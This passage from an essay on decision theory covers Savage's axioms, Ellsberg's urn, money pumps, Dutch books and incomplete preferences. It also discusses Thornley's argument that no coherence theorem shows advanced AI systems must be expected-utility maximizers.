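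Savage also sometimes treated every function from states to outcomes as an act that the agent can rank, an assumption missing from his list. The omelet table has two states and six distinct outcomes, which gives 36 such functions. Only three of them are available to John, and many of the others are impossible. The second half of Savage's proof needs a constant act for every outcome, meaning an act that produces that outcome in every state. For example, the constant act for a good six-egg omelet would have to produce one even when one of the six eggs is rotten.

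Gaifman and Liu credit Peter Fishburn with noticing that the proof needs this assumption. One response is to replace each outcome with an amount of money that John values just as much, since he can receive money in any state. Gaifman and Liu object that the theory was attractive because it could evaluate things other than money.

Their own repair is better. They prove that two constant acts are enough for any problem with finitely many acts, events and outcomes, provided the agent prefers one of the two to the other. John might use "a dollar" and "nothing". The hidden premise about constant acts was therefore much stronger than necessary, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof fails without its hidden premise. They also remove a technical assumption about combining infinitely many events, which had bothered Savage. John still has to rank many acts he will never have the chance to perform,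 because the axiom about small events remains.

### Aumann's objection

Robert Aumann raised a more serious difficulty in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987. In his example, a man's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and someone offers him bets to find out how likely he thinks she is to survive. He may prefer a bet that pays $60 if she lives to one that pays $60 if she dies, even if he considers the two outcomes equally likely, because he would enjoy money less without her.

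Baccelli calls the man Mr. Smith and considers several versions of the case. In one, Mr. Smith thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving, and her death would make him more cautious about money. His utility for x dollars is x if she lives and √x if she dies. He could bet either on her death or on an event that has a 10% probability and can happen only if she lives.

- For a prize of $100, the bet on the 10% event is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5.
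- For a prize of $9, the bet on the 10% event is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, and the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √9 = 1.5.

His preference changes with the stakes, so he violates Savage's fourth axiom. But he has definite probabilities, he maximizes expected utility, and his grief isn't a failure of reasoning. Baccelli concludes that the axiom is needed for bets to measure a person's probabilities, but that rationality doesn't require it.

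Savage answered that such cases misdescribe the outcomes. "$50" should become "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed". He had made a similar point in 1954 about a woman choosing between a tennis racquet and a bathing suit for a picnic. He argued that the outcomes are experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends, rather than the racquet and the suit.

This answer makes the problem of impossible acts worse, because there must now be an act that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Baccelli adds that the new description automatically removes every violation of the third and fourth axioms, although Savage offered these axioms as conditions that an agent's preferences might fail to meet. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) maintains that assuming the same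 outcomes in every state "makes no sense" where there is a risk of death or serious injury.

### The same choices with different probabilities

Suppose instead that Mr. Smith would enjoy every dollar half as much if his wife died. His preferences then satisfy all of Savage's axioms, yet the theorem assigns him the wrong beliefs. The table shows the value of three bets to each of three men.

| Bet | Survival ½ likely; a dollar worth 1 if she lives, ½ if she dies | Survival ⅔ likely; a dollar always worth 1 | Survival 1/10 likely; a dollar worth 18 if she lives, 1 if she dies |
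|---|---|---|---|
| $60 if she lives | 30 | 40 | 108 |
| $60 if she dies | 15 | 20 | 54 |
| $30 either way | 22.5 | 30 | 81 |

Each column is a fixed multiple of the others, so the three men would make the same choice between any two bets, and Savage's method assigns each man the same probability, ⅔. But Mr. Smith, the man in the first column, thinks his wife has an even chance.

The same trick works for any probabilities. If we double an event's probability and halve all the utilities within it, their product stays the same. Baccelli (2021) observes that we could therefore describe every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms as having the same beliefs, for example that all states are equally likely, however differently the agents behave. Savage correctly proves that the probabilities are unique, but only among descriptions in which utility doesn't vary by state. Adding axioms about choices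 can't single out one description of an agent, because all the descriptions imply the same choices.

One remedy, proposed by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, is to ask Mr. Smith about hypothetical lotteries. For example, he might compare an 80% chance that his wife lives and he gets $50 with a 60% chance that she lives and he gets $100, where in both cases she otherwise dies. The lotteries specify her chances, so his answers reveal his utilities without involving his beliefs. We can then work out his beliefs from his ordinary bets. But nobody can offer him a real choice between chances of his wife's survival, so we have to rely on what he says he would prefer.

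The damage to the forecast about AI is limited, because choices fix the product of probability and utility in each state, and that is enough to predict further choices of the same kind. But we can't use the theorem to identify an AI system's beliefs and desires separately.

### The Ellsberg urn

A problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 challenges the sure-thing principle in a different way. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball.

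| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $90 | nothing | nothing |
| On black | nothing | $90 | nothing |
| On red or yellow | $90 | nothing | $90 |
| On black or yellow | nothing | $90 | $90 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose chances they know.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black means red is more probable than black. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means P(black) + P(yellow) is greater than P(red) + P(yellow), so black is more probable than red. The utility of money can't explain these choices, because there are only two prizes and everybody prefers the larger one. Quiggin's formula, which accommodates Allais's gambles, can't explain them either, because it starts from a probability for each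 event and always gives a more probable event more weight.

The choices violate the sure-thing principle. The first two bets both pay nothing on yellow, and the last two both pay $90. Under that principle, changing the shared outcome shouldn't change the preference.

Kopylov (2003), in *Subjective Probabilities on "Small" Domains*, responds by deriving probabilities for only some events. A person can act on a probability of ⅓ for red and ⅔ for "black or yellow" without assigning any probability to black alone.

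Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, go further and defend the common choices. They argue that without information, any choice of probabilities is arbitrary, and it is more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise. A supporter of Savage can reply that 30 black and 30 yellow is the obvious guess, since nothing favours either colour, and that being indifferent between red and black on that basis is reasonable. But it is hard to see why everyone must treat a guess of 30 black balls exactly like a count of 30 red ones, as the sure-thing principle requires. People who care about the difference have a reason to reject the principle that doesn't depend on confusion or regret.

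### Non-additive weights and worst cases

In 1989 Schmeidler published a theory that weakens the sure-thing principle. The agent values acts with Quiggin's formula, except that the weights are assigned directly to events instead of being derived from probabilities. When two events can't both happen, the weight of "one or the other" needn't equal the sum of their separate weights. The resulting value is called a Choquet expectation, after the mathematician Gustave Choquet.

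In the same year, Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed that an agent may have a set of probability distributions. She works out an act's expected utility under each one and judges the act by the lowest. Suppose she thinks the urn has between 20 and 40 black balls, and she values every dollar equally.

| Bet for $90 | Fewest winning balls | Value |
|---|---|---|
| On red | 30 | $30 |
| On black | 20 | $20 |
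| On red or yellow | 50 | $50 |
| On black or yellow | 60 | $60 |

She makes both of the common choices. If we use the lowest probability of each event as its weight, the Choquet expectation gives the same values here. The two theories differ in general, because Schmeidler's weights can also represent someone who likes unknown chances.

Under the worst-case rule, a hedge can be worth more than either of the bets in it. She values bets on black and on yellow at $20 each. Half of each bet together pays $45 if the ball is either colour, and she values this combination at $30 because 60 of the balls win however many of them are black. An expected-utility maximizer who valued each bet at $20 would value the combination at $20 too.

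Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, apply these rules to AIXI, an idealized AI agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers an enormous range of hypotheses about its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Some of the hypotheses stop making predictions, so the probabilities of everything that might happen next add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter treat the missing probability as ignorance, whereas theorists have often treated it as the agent's chance of dying. Any distribution that fills the gap is then possible, and the Choquet expectation is the lowest expected reward under any of them.

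The agent's choice can depend on whether missing probability means death or ignorance. In one of their examples, a safe action always earns a reward of 1. A risky action earns 2, but half of the remaining probability disappears each time the agent takes it. Rewards count for ½ at the first step, ¼ at the second, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking the risk is worth only ⅔. If it means ignorance, always taking the risk is worth 4/3, because the lowest reward in this environment is 1 and the agent can expect at least that at every step from then on.

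Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations agree when the lowest possible reward is zero. They concede that viewing the gap as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. Still, their result shows that a theorist can define an ideal agent of this kind without assuming that its beliefs are ordinary probabilities. They also note that their Choquet values are ordinary expected utilities for an agent that assigns suitable utilities to histories that break off. The same behaviour can therefore count as pessimism about the unknown or as expected-utility maximization.

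### Whether the numbers describe the agent's mind

Lyle Zynda used this kind of redescription in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) to argue against inferring people's beliefs from the theorem. Preferences that fit probabilities and expected utility also fit degrees of belief that break the rules of probability, if these are combined with a different rule for choosing. Suppose someone grades her beliefs from 1 to 10, so that a probability p becomes 9p + 1. Her grades for heads and tails on a fair coin are 5.5 each, which add up to 11, more than the 10 she gives a certainty. If she subtracts 1 from every grade before using it to weight utilities, she makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximizer.

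Other cases are harder to dismiss than this example, which may look like a mere change of units, as Cox said of his scales. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* distinguishes descriptions that differ only in wording from those that describe different minds. A man who thinks his wife has a one in ten chance of surviving is surely in a different state of mind from one who thinks she has a two in three chance, although the table above shows that they might make the same bets.

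Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue more generally that being able to represent something a certain way doesn't show that it is that way. We can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it doesn't follow that it is one. In their main example, Sherlock Holmes is an expected-utility maximizer until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. The theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, which no longer match his beliefs and desires.

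We need another premise to connect the theorem's numbers to an agent's beliefs and desires, and Meacham and Weisberg argue that every candidate fails. An empirical claim about people fails because people regularly break the axioms, for instance by driving across town to save $10 on groceries but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. If we instead define an agent's beliefs and utilities as whatever numbers the theorem produces, then anyone who has them maximizes expected utility by definition, and "you should maximize expected utility" gives no guidance.

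Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, accepts the criticism and takes probabilities and utilities as given instead of deriving them from preferences. He then tries to justify the rule for combining them, starting from the principle that one should prefer an act that does better in every state.

Interpretivists resist the argument about Holmes because they think that having certain beliefs and desires just is behaving in a way that those beliefs and desires make sense of. So if Holmes still acts in every way to protect Irene Adler, they will deny that he wants to harm her. The lecture slides *Day 2* trace a version of this view to Frank Ramsey, for whom a higher degree of belief means a willingness to bet at shorter odds.

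This is a reasonable view of belief, and it may suit a machine better than a person. But it doesn't by itself let the theorem identify Mr. Smith's beliefs, because his choices fit many different beliefs equally well. An interpretivist also has to consider evidence other than his choices between bets, such as whether he is frightened or what he tells his wife. Meacham and Weisberg stress that beliefs affect emotions as well as actions, and that emotions can override beliefs. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless will still leave the room to avoid one. Once all this counts as evidence, the theorem is only one part of the case for attributing particular beliefs to an agent.

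### Jeffrey and Bolker's alternative

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which relied on mathematics by Ethan Bolker, avoids Savage's impossible acts by treating states, outcomes and acts all as propositions. The agent ranks propositions by how welcome she would find the news that they are true. John compares "I break the egg into the bowl" with "I throw the egg away". The desirability of each proposition is the average of its desirability if the egg is good and its desirability if the egg is rotten, weighted by how probable a good or rotten egg is given that proposition. He never has to consider a six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg, because that proposition is a contradiction and the ranking excludes contradictions.

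The theory keeps some structural axioms. The agent must rank all propositions except the contradictory one. She must also be able to divide any proposition into more specific ones without end, so this theory too excludes an agent who recognizes only finitely many possibilities.

It also needs an axiom called impartiality, which does a similar job to Savage's axiom about stakes. Suppose two incompatible propositions, A and B, are equally welcome, and C is less welcome and incompatible with both. If "A or C" is as welcome as "B or C", then A and B must be equally probable, because C lowers both by the same amount. Impartiality requires that the result of this test be the same whichever C one uses. Jeffrey admitted that the axiom was there because the proof needed it, and that its justification was prior belief in the result. It therefore has less independent support than the sure-thing principle,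 which Savage could defend with the story of the businessman.

The theory also determines the agent's beliefs less precisely. Suppose dry weather and rain each have a probability of ½, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. The same ranking of news fits probabilities of ¾ and ¼, with desirabilities of ⅔ and −2. The second description comes from multiplying every proposition's probability by 1 + d/2, where d is its original desirability, and dividing its desirability by the same amount. This works as long as no news, however specific, has an original desirability of −2 or less. The probabilities are unique only if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit.

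Savage's theorem seems to do better here, since it yields unique probabilities even when utilities are bounded. But it does so by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state, the assumption that fails for Mr. Smith.

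## Money pumps, Dutch books and the axiom of completeness

Representation theorems don't involve losses, so theorists use money pumps and Dutch books to argue that breaking an axiom is costly. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves her worse off than she could have been. A Dutch book does the same with bets. These arguments are meant to support the axioms without presupposing expected utility, since people who have never heard of the theory still don't want to pay for nothing. But each argument has premises about how the agent decides, and someone who doubts the theory may reject those premises and keep her preferences.

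### Three contracts and a dean

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. He begins with a job candidate in 1955 who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each step down in rank brings only $500 more. But his preferences form a cycle, because he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, which pays $1,000 less.

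The dean charges $20 for each exchange. The candidate swaps the full professorship for the assistant professorship, then the assistant for the associate, then the associate for the full. He now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

This version of the money pump fails if the candidate knows that exactly three offers are coming, because he can reason backwards from the last. He would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would only lead him back to the full professorship, $60 poorer. He therefore buys the assistant professorship for $20 and stops. Nobody has exploited him, because he has paid for something he wanted.

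Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that foresight causes the loss.

1. For $20, the dean will leave the candidate alone with the full professorship.
2. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers him the associate professorship for nothing.
3. If he refuses again, the dean offers him the assistant professorship for nothing.

The candidate would accept the third offer, because he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. Knowing this, he would accept the second, because he prefers the associate professorship to the assistant one. So at the start he is choosing between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship, and he pays the $20. He could have kept the full professorship without paying anything by refusing all three offers. With more rounds of offers, the initial payment can exceed $1,000,000.

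The argument assumes that the candidate prefers each contract by enough to pay something for it, that he can predict his own later choices, and that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept. It also assumes what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, which means that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those he has already turned down.

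Critics attack the separability premise. The online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* asks why an agent shouldn't look at the whole series of offers and choose a plan. The candidate could plan to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit such a "resolute" chooser, but replies that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rationality applies to actions one at a time.

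Most people who doubt expected utility can accept Gustafsson's premises here, because the preferences they defend aren't circular. The agents in Quiggin's and Buchak's theories, and people who make the common choices in Ellsberg's problem, can all rank their options from best to worst. Resoluteness would also be uncomfortable for the candidate, who would have to turn down the assistant professorship at the third offer despite preferring it. So this is a good argument against circular preferences, except perhaps to a supporter of Fishburn's theory, which gives up transitivity. But an agent without circular preferences can still be far from maximizing expected utility.

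### A similar pump against violators of independence

Suppose someone prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Like the common answers to Allais's problem, these preferences violate independence. Gustafsson's pump for such a person works as follows, with a made-up fee of $100.

She holds a ticket that depends on the roll of a die. On a roll of 1 to 4, she gets a coin toss for $3 million. On a 5 or 6, she gets nothing. Overall, she has a one-in-three chance of winning $3 million. Before the roll, a dealer offers not to propose a trade later if she pays him $100. If she refuses and the die shows 1 to 4, he will offer her a certain $1 million in place of the coin toss.

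She knows that she would accept the $1 million, so refusing to pay the $100 would give her a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She would rather pay $100 and keep her ticket than take that chance, so she pays. If she had refused both offers, she would have kept both the ticket and the $100.

Here the doubter has more reason to reject separability, which requires her, once the die has landed, to ignore the ways her gamble could have gone badly. That requirement is close to the independence axiom itself. But if she rejects it, she can keep her ticket without paying only by turning down the $1 million when she prefers it to the coin toss. Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against one's own present preference. A violator of independence therefore has to choose between two unattractive options, but the pump doesn't show that she is already committed to the axiom.

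### De Finetti's Dutch book

Bruno de Finetti's argument concerns degrees of belief, which he treated as prices. If someone believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and she will sell such a ticket for the same amount. Suppose she also believes to degree 0.6 that it won't rain. A bookmaker sells her one ticket that pays if it rains and another that pays if it doesn't.

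| Her gain | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain, for $0.60 | $0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Ticket on no rain, for $0.60 | −$0.60 | $0.40 |
| Both | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

She loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both degrees were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the two tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1. She avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to $1. Other sets of bets guarantee a loss for someone whose prices violate the other rules of probability, but no set of bets can do so if the prices obey all the rules.

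The bets all take place at once, so the argument doesn't depend on what the agent remembers or plans. As Rabinowicz reports in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi accepts arguments like this one, which rely on losses at a single time, but rejects all those that involve a series of choices. Rabinowicz disagrees with him.

De Finetti's argument instead needs the package premise, which is that an agent who finds each of several bets acceptable on its own will accept them all together. Without it, the woman could buy the ticket on rain and then refuse the other ticket because holding both would guarantee a loss.

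The package premise comes close to assuming additivity. The two tickets together are worth exactly $1, because one of them is sure to pay. If the value of a pair of bets is always the sum of their separate values, the two prices must add up to $1, which is the sum rule for probabilities.

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Suppose a woman has two bets on the same draw, one on black and one on "red or yellow", and each pays $90 if it wins. She would pay $1 to exchange the bet on black for one on red, and $1 to exchange the bet on "red or yellow" for one on "black or yellow". If a bookmaker sells her both exchanges, she loses $2 for certain, because the old pair and the new pair each pay exactly $90 in total whichever ball is drawn.

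But she makes these exchanges only if she considers each bet separately. If she considers everything she holds, she will refuse the first exchange, because it would replace a certain $90 with two bets that together pay $180 on red, $90 on yellow and nothing on black. If she thinks there may be as few as 20 yellow balls, the worst-case rule values these bets at $80.

The Dutch book argument therefore begs the question against someone who doubts that beliefs should be additive, because she has the same reason to doubt the package premise. It works better on someone who already adds up the values of small bets, as most people do without thinking. She learns that this habit commits her to the rules of probability.

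### The complete class theorem

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved a theorem that does connect losses with expected utility. It concerns policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. In the simplest case, with finitely many possibilities, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every state a probability above zero.

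Take a market trader who must choose her stock without seeing a forecast.

| Stock | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | $0 | $40 |
| Ice cream | $40 | $0 |
| Some of each | $30 | $30 |

If she tosses a coin to decide between umbrellas and ice cream, her average loss is $20 in either weather, so the coin toss dominates the mixed stock. The mixed stock is also never the best choice, whatever the probability of rain, because at least one of umbrellas and ice cream always has an expected loss of $20 or less. If the mixed stock lost only $10, nothing would dominate it, and it would be the best choice whenever the probability of rain was between ¼ and ¾.

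To prove the theorem, we can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its losses in rain and in dry weather. If no available policy dominates the chosen one, we can draw a straight line through the chosen policy's point that separates the available policies from all the points that would be better. The slope of this line gives the probabilities of rain and dry weather.

The proof assumes a numerical loss for every action in every state. An agent who can't compare some of the outcomes has no such numbers, so the proof can't plot its points or draw its line. The theorem also assumes that a coin toss between losing nothing and losing $40 is exactly as bad as a certain loss of $20. This is expected utility for known chances, which people with Allais's preferences reject. Wald's theorem is a good reason to use probabilities for someone who already has numerical utilities and averages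 them over known chances, but it can't show that anyone else should have such utilities or average them.

### Thornley's claim

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, centred his criticism of the AI argument on this gap. He denied that any theorem states that an agent is liable to pursue a strategy dominated by another available strategy unless the agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Step 2 of the forecast relies on a claim of this kind.

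Thornley reviewed the theorems that people had cited. Those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey don't involve dominated strategies. Cox's theorem and the Dutch books are about beliefs and don't constrain preferences. Wald's complete class theorem does involve dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Yudkowsky's essay had named Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem as the professional versions of its informal demonstrations.

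Thornley traced the mistake to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who said he had derived the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and continuity. If so, the AI argument relied on completeness from the beginning without stating it, although von Neumann and Morgenstern had listed it as an axiom.

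Money-pump arguments might still justify the axioms that the theorems assume. But these arguments rely on assumptions about how agents choose, as well as what they prefer. Thornley focused on the money-pump argument for completeness because an agent with incomplete preferences can't be an expected-utility maximizer, whatever other axioms it satisfies.

### An egg, an album and a one-dollar fee

Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to or subtracted from either. Her preferences are then incomplete. Bales, Cohen and Handfield observe in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that such preferences are everywhere in ordinary life, although they are irrational according to standard theory.

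The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for this case in 1997. A is the egg, A-minus is the egg less a dollar, and B is the album. The woman prefers A to A-minus, but she can't compare either with B.

1. She owns the egg, and a dealer offers her the album for it.
2. If she accepts, he offers to return the egg for the album and $1.

Nothing in her preferences forbids either trade. If she makes both, she ends up with A-minus when she could have kept A.

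Her preferences don't require her to make the trades either, and Thornley proposes that she avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has traded the egg for the album, she keeps the album. This is no sacrifice, because she doesn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

Thornley also proves that the rule never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can reason backwards. Suppose the rule forbade one of her two remaining options because it was worse than the egg, and she liked the other option even less. Then, by transitivity, both would be worse than the egg, and she would have foreseen this and kept the egg.

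After a reader raised a case like the following, Thornley limited the rule to situations in which the agent hasn't learned the result of any gamble since turning down the earlier option. Suppose she turns down $50 for a promising gamble that turns out to pay only $10, and someone then offers her $49 in exchange for the $10. The original rule would forbid her to accept, because $49 is worse than the $50 she turned down.

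An agent who follows this rule and knows what offers to expect avoids dominated strategies without maximizing expected utility. On this view, the claim that only expected-utility maximizers avoid dominated strategies is false, which is why no theorem proves it.

### Gustafsson's pump with four offers

Gustafsson accepts that Chang's pump doesn't force the woman to lose anything, but he argues that the first trade is still irrational. By separability, the egg no longer matters once she has given it up, so it isn't irrational for her to then choose the egg less a dollar over the album. Yet the two trades together are irrational, because she ends up with the egg less a dollar when she could have kept the egg and the dollar. Gustafsson holds that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are irrational, so the first trade must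 be the irrational one. He adds that what she will do later can't affect whether a choice is rational now, so giving up the egg is irrational even if she would go on to keep the album.

So, as a precaution, the agent shouldn't give up something for a choice between a worse version of it and something she doesn't prefer to it. Gustafsson then designs a series of offers that uses this precaution to exploit her. She owns the egg, and the dealer makes each offer only if she has refused the previous one.

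1. She can pay $1 to keep the egg and end the offers.
2. She can pay $2 to keep the egg and end the offers.
3. She can exchange the egg for the album.
4. She can exchange the egg for the album and pay $1.

She might accept or refuse the fourth offer, so if she refuses the third, she risks ending up with the album less $1. As a precaution, she should therefore take the album at the third offer, while it is free. This means that at the second offer she is choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and she might choose either. So at the first offer, as a precaution, she should pay $1 rather than risk paying $2. If she had refused all four offers, she would have kept the egg without paying anything.

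Under Thornley's rule, a woman who has turned down the free album won't go on to pay $1 for it. She can safely refuse the third offer, so she has no reason to pay at the first as a precaution.

The case therefore depends on separability, and the doubter has stronger grounds for rejecting it here than in the earlier pumps. Gustafsson's complaint that a resolute agent acts against her preference doesn't apply to the woman with the album, because she has no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar. He also argues that an agent's preferences look irrational if she has to change them to escape a pump, but Thornley's agent keeps hers. She considers what she has turned down only when her preferences don't settle a choice, which seems a sensible use of memory.

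Gustafsson's conclusion is also about what rationality requires, while the forecast is about what AI systems will do. He needs only one possible situation, however unlikely, in which incomplete preferences force a loss. He also says that his argument against cyclic preferences is not meant to show that avoiding them is useful. The forecast would need the further premise that advanced AI systems ignore the options they have turned down, and any system with a memory might take those options into account.

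Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, for the form of independence that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem needs, and for continuity all use completeness, so they fail if the argument for completeness fails. He also acknowledges that his argument for continuity is only almost a money pump, because the exploiter takes a tiny risk of having to give something up.

### Petersen's extension to uncertainty

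Thornley's proof covers agents who know what offers to expect. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, extends the result to agents who face chance events. Under his rule, the agent lists the plans that are acceptable by her current preferences, removes any that another plan on the list would have beaten at an earlier stage, and follows any of the rest. She never has to choose an option she likes less than another.

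Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. The result holds for an agent who picks a plan and reconsiders it at each step, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do afterwards. For an agent who reasons backwards from the end, it holds without that condition. Instead of full transitivity, the proof needs only that preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it.

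One worry is that such an agent will gradually come to behave as if her preferences were complete, because each time she turns something down, the rule restricts what she can do later. Thornley concedes that she would have to act this way after a wide enough range of past choices, though this might take very long or never happen. Petersen calls the worry trammelling and answers it with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off towards the water.

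Petersen admits that some trammelling can occur when the agent meets options she had never considered, but he proves limits on it. Suppose her options fall into groups, and she can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. Her choice then always remains arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth objected that this only moves the problem to the start, when the agent picks a plan. If she then behaves as though her preferences were complete, it hardly matters that she could have picked another plan. Petersen replied that no complete ranking fits her choices across different occasions. Offered an egg, an egg plus a dollar, and an album, she may take the album one day and the egg plus a dollar the next. If she were indifferent between those two, she would have to prefer the album to the plain egg, and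 she doesn't. Wentworth is right that she may appear to have complete preferences within a single plan, but that doesn't restore the argument for expected utility, because she avoided dominated plans without first completing her preferences.

### A contract about pizza

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) gives a different reason to expect complete preferences. Four years earlier, Wentworth had argued that incomplete preferences needn't lead to dominated strategies, but he changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In their example, John and David are sharing a pizza, and the table gives their utilities.

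| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Somebody occasionally offers John and David a random pizza topping in place of the one they have, and they accept only if both prefer it. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

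They can both gain by signing a contract in advance. With some probability John gives up his veto on anchovy, and with some other probability David gives up his on pepperoni. They choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only net effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni when they would have had mushroom. If this happens 10% of the time, each one's expected utility rises by 0.1. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them, unless the gaps are so limited that a utility function already fits.

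Someone who doubts expected utility can accept much of this. Replacing some chance of mushroom with an equal chance of pepperoni is an improvement for both men under Quiggin's formula too. But the pair lose out because they judge each offer on its own, and Thornley replies that they don't have to. He proposes that they avoid any series of trades if another available series is at least as good for both and better for one. If they know that an offer of pepperoni will follow the offer of anchovy, they should accept both. If they don't look ahead, they won't notice what they are missing, so they have no reason to sign a contract.

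Wentworth answered that an agent can think ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley's rule can account for this by treating a trade as a gamble on later offers. Suppose John and David have mushroom and are considering a plan to take anchovy now and pepperoni if it is offered. If the chance of pepperoni is 60%, the plan has an expected utility of 2.4 for David and 2.2 for John, so both prefer it to mushroom. If the chance is 40%, John's expected utility falls to 1.8, and they may accept or refuse the anchovy. They do not knowingly choose a dominated plan in either case.

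A narrower form of the argument about contracts still holds. A designer who looks ahead might complete the preferences of an agent that can't look ahead, so that it doesn't miss gains the designer can foresee. Thornley accepts this but points out that the designer could also choose to leave the preferences incomplete, as some AI researchers now want to do. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and that the contract may fail if they expect different offers.

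Uncertainty about future offers is nevertheless the weakest point of Thornley's case. In discussion he has become less confident that advanced AI systems will know their trades in advance. Without that assumption, he says, there may be reason to expect them to have transitive preferences. That would not show that their preferences are complete. An agent with complete preferences can also miss a better offer that it didn't expect.

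### Whether the dispute is about a word

Many readers thought Thornley's title was wrong. They counted any theorem that links principles of consistent choice to some property of the agent as a coherence theorem, and by that definition the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem obviously qualifies. One reader compared the title to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem don't always hold.

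Thornley was content to let people use the phrase "coherence theorem" as they liked, but he argued that step 2 is unsupported on any definition. Nobody has produced a theorem that connects a failure to maximize expected utility with dominated strategies, and the weaker theorems that do exist don't support the step. This reply is correct, and it doesn't depend on the paper's title.

Another objection was that the theorems are still relevant because they show which principles an agent must give up if it doesn't maximize expected utility. Some readers found completeness so reasonable that they asked for a concrete example of a powerful, useful system without it. Others suggested candidates, such as a system for which ranking every pair of options would take too much computation, or one that imitates human values, including their gaps. Readers also pointed to work that represents preferences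 with a set of expected utilities, such as *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006).

Some readers said that nobody had made the strong claim that every advanced AI must be a perfect maximizer. A system might break the axioms only in a situation that never arises. Thornley answered that he was attacking a weaker claim, that every agent that isn't a maximizer would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. His agent with the egg and the album is meant to show that even the weaker claim is false. The theorems remain relevant as a list of ways to depart from expected utility, but they don't show that every departure leaves the agent worse off in a way it would recognize.

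Incomplete preferences may also raise a problem that doesn't involve exploitation. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, considers the principle that anyone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. He proves that this principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes.

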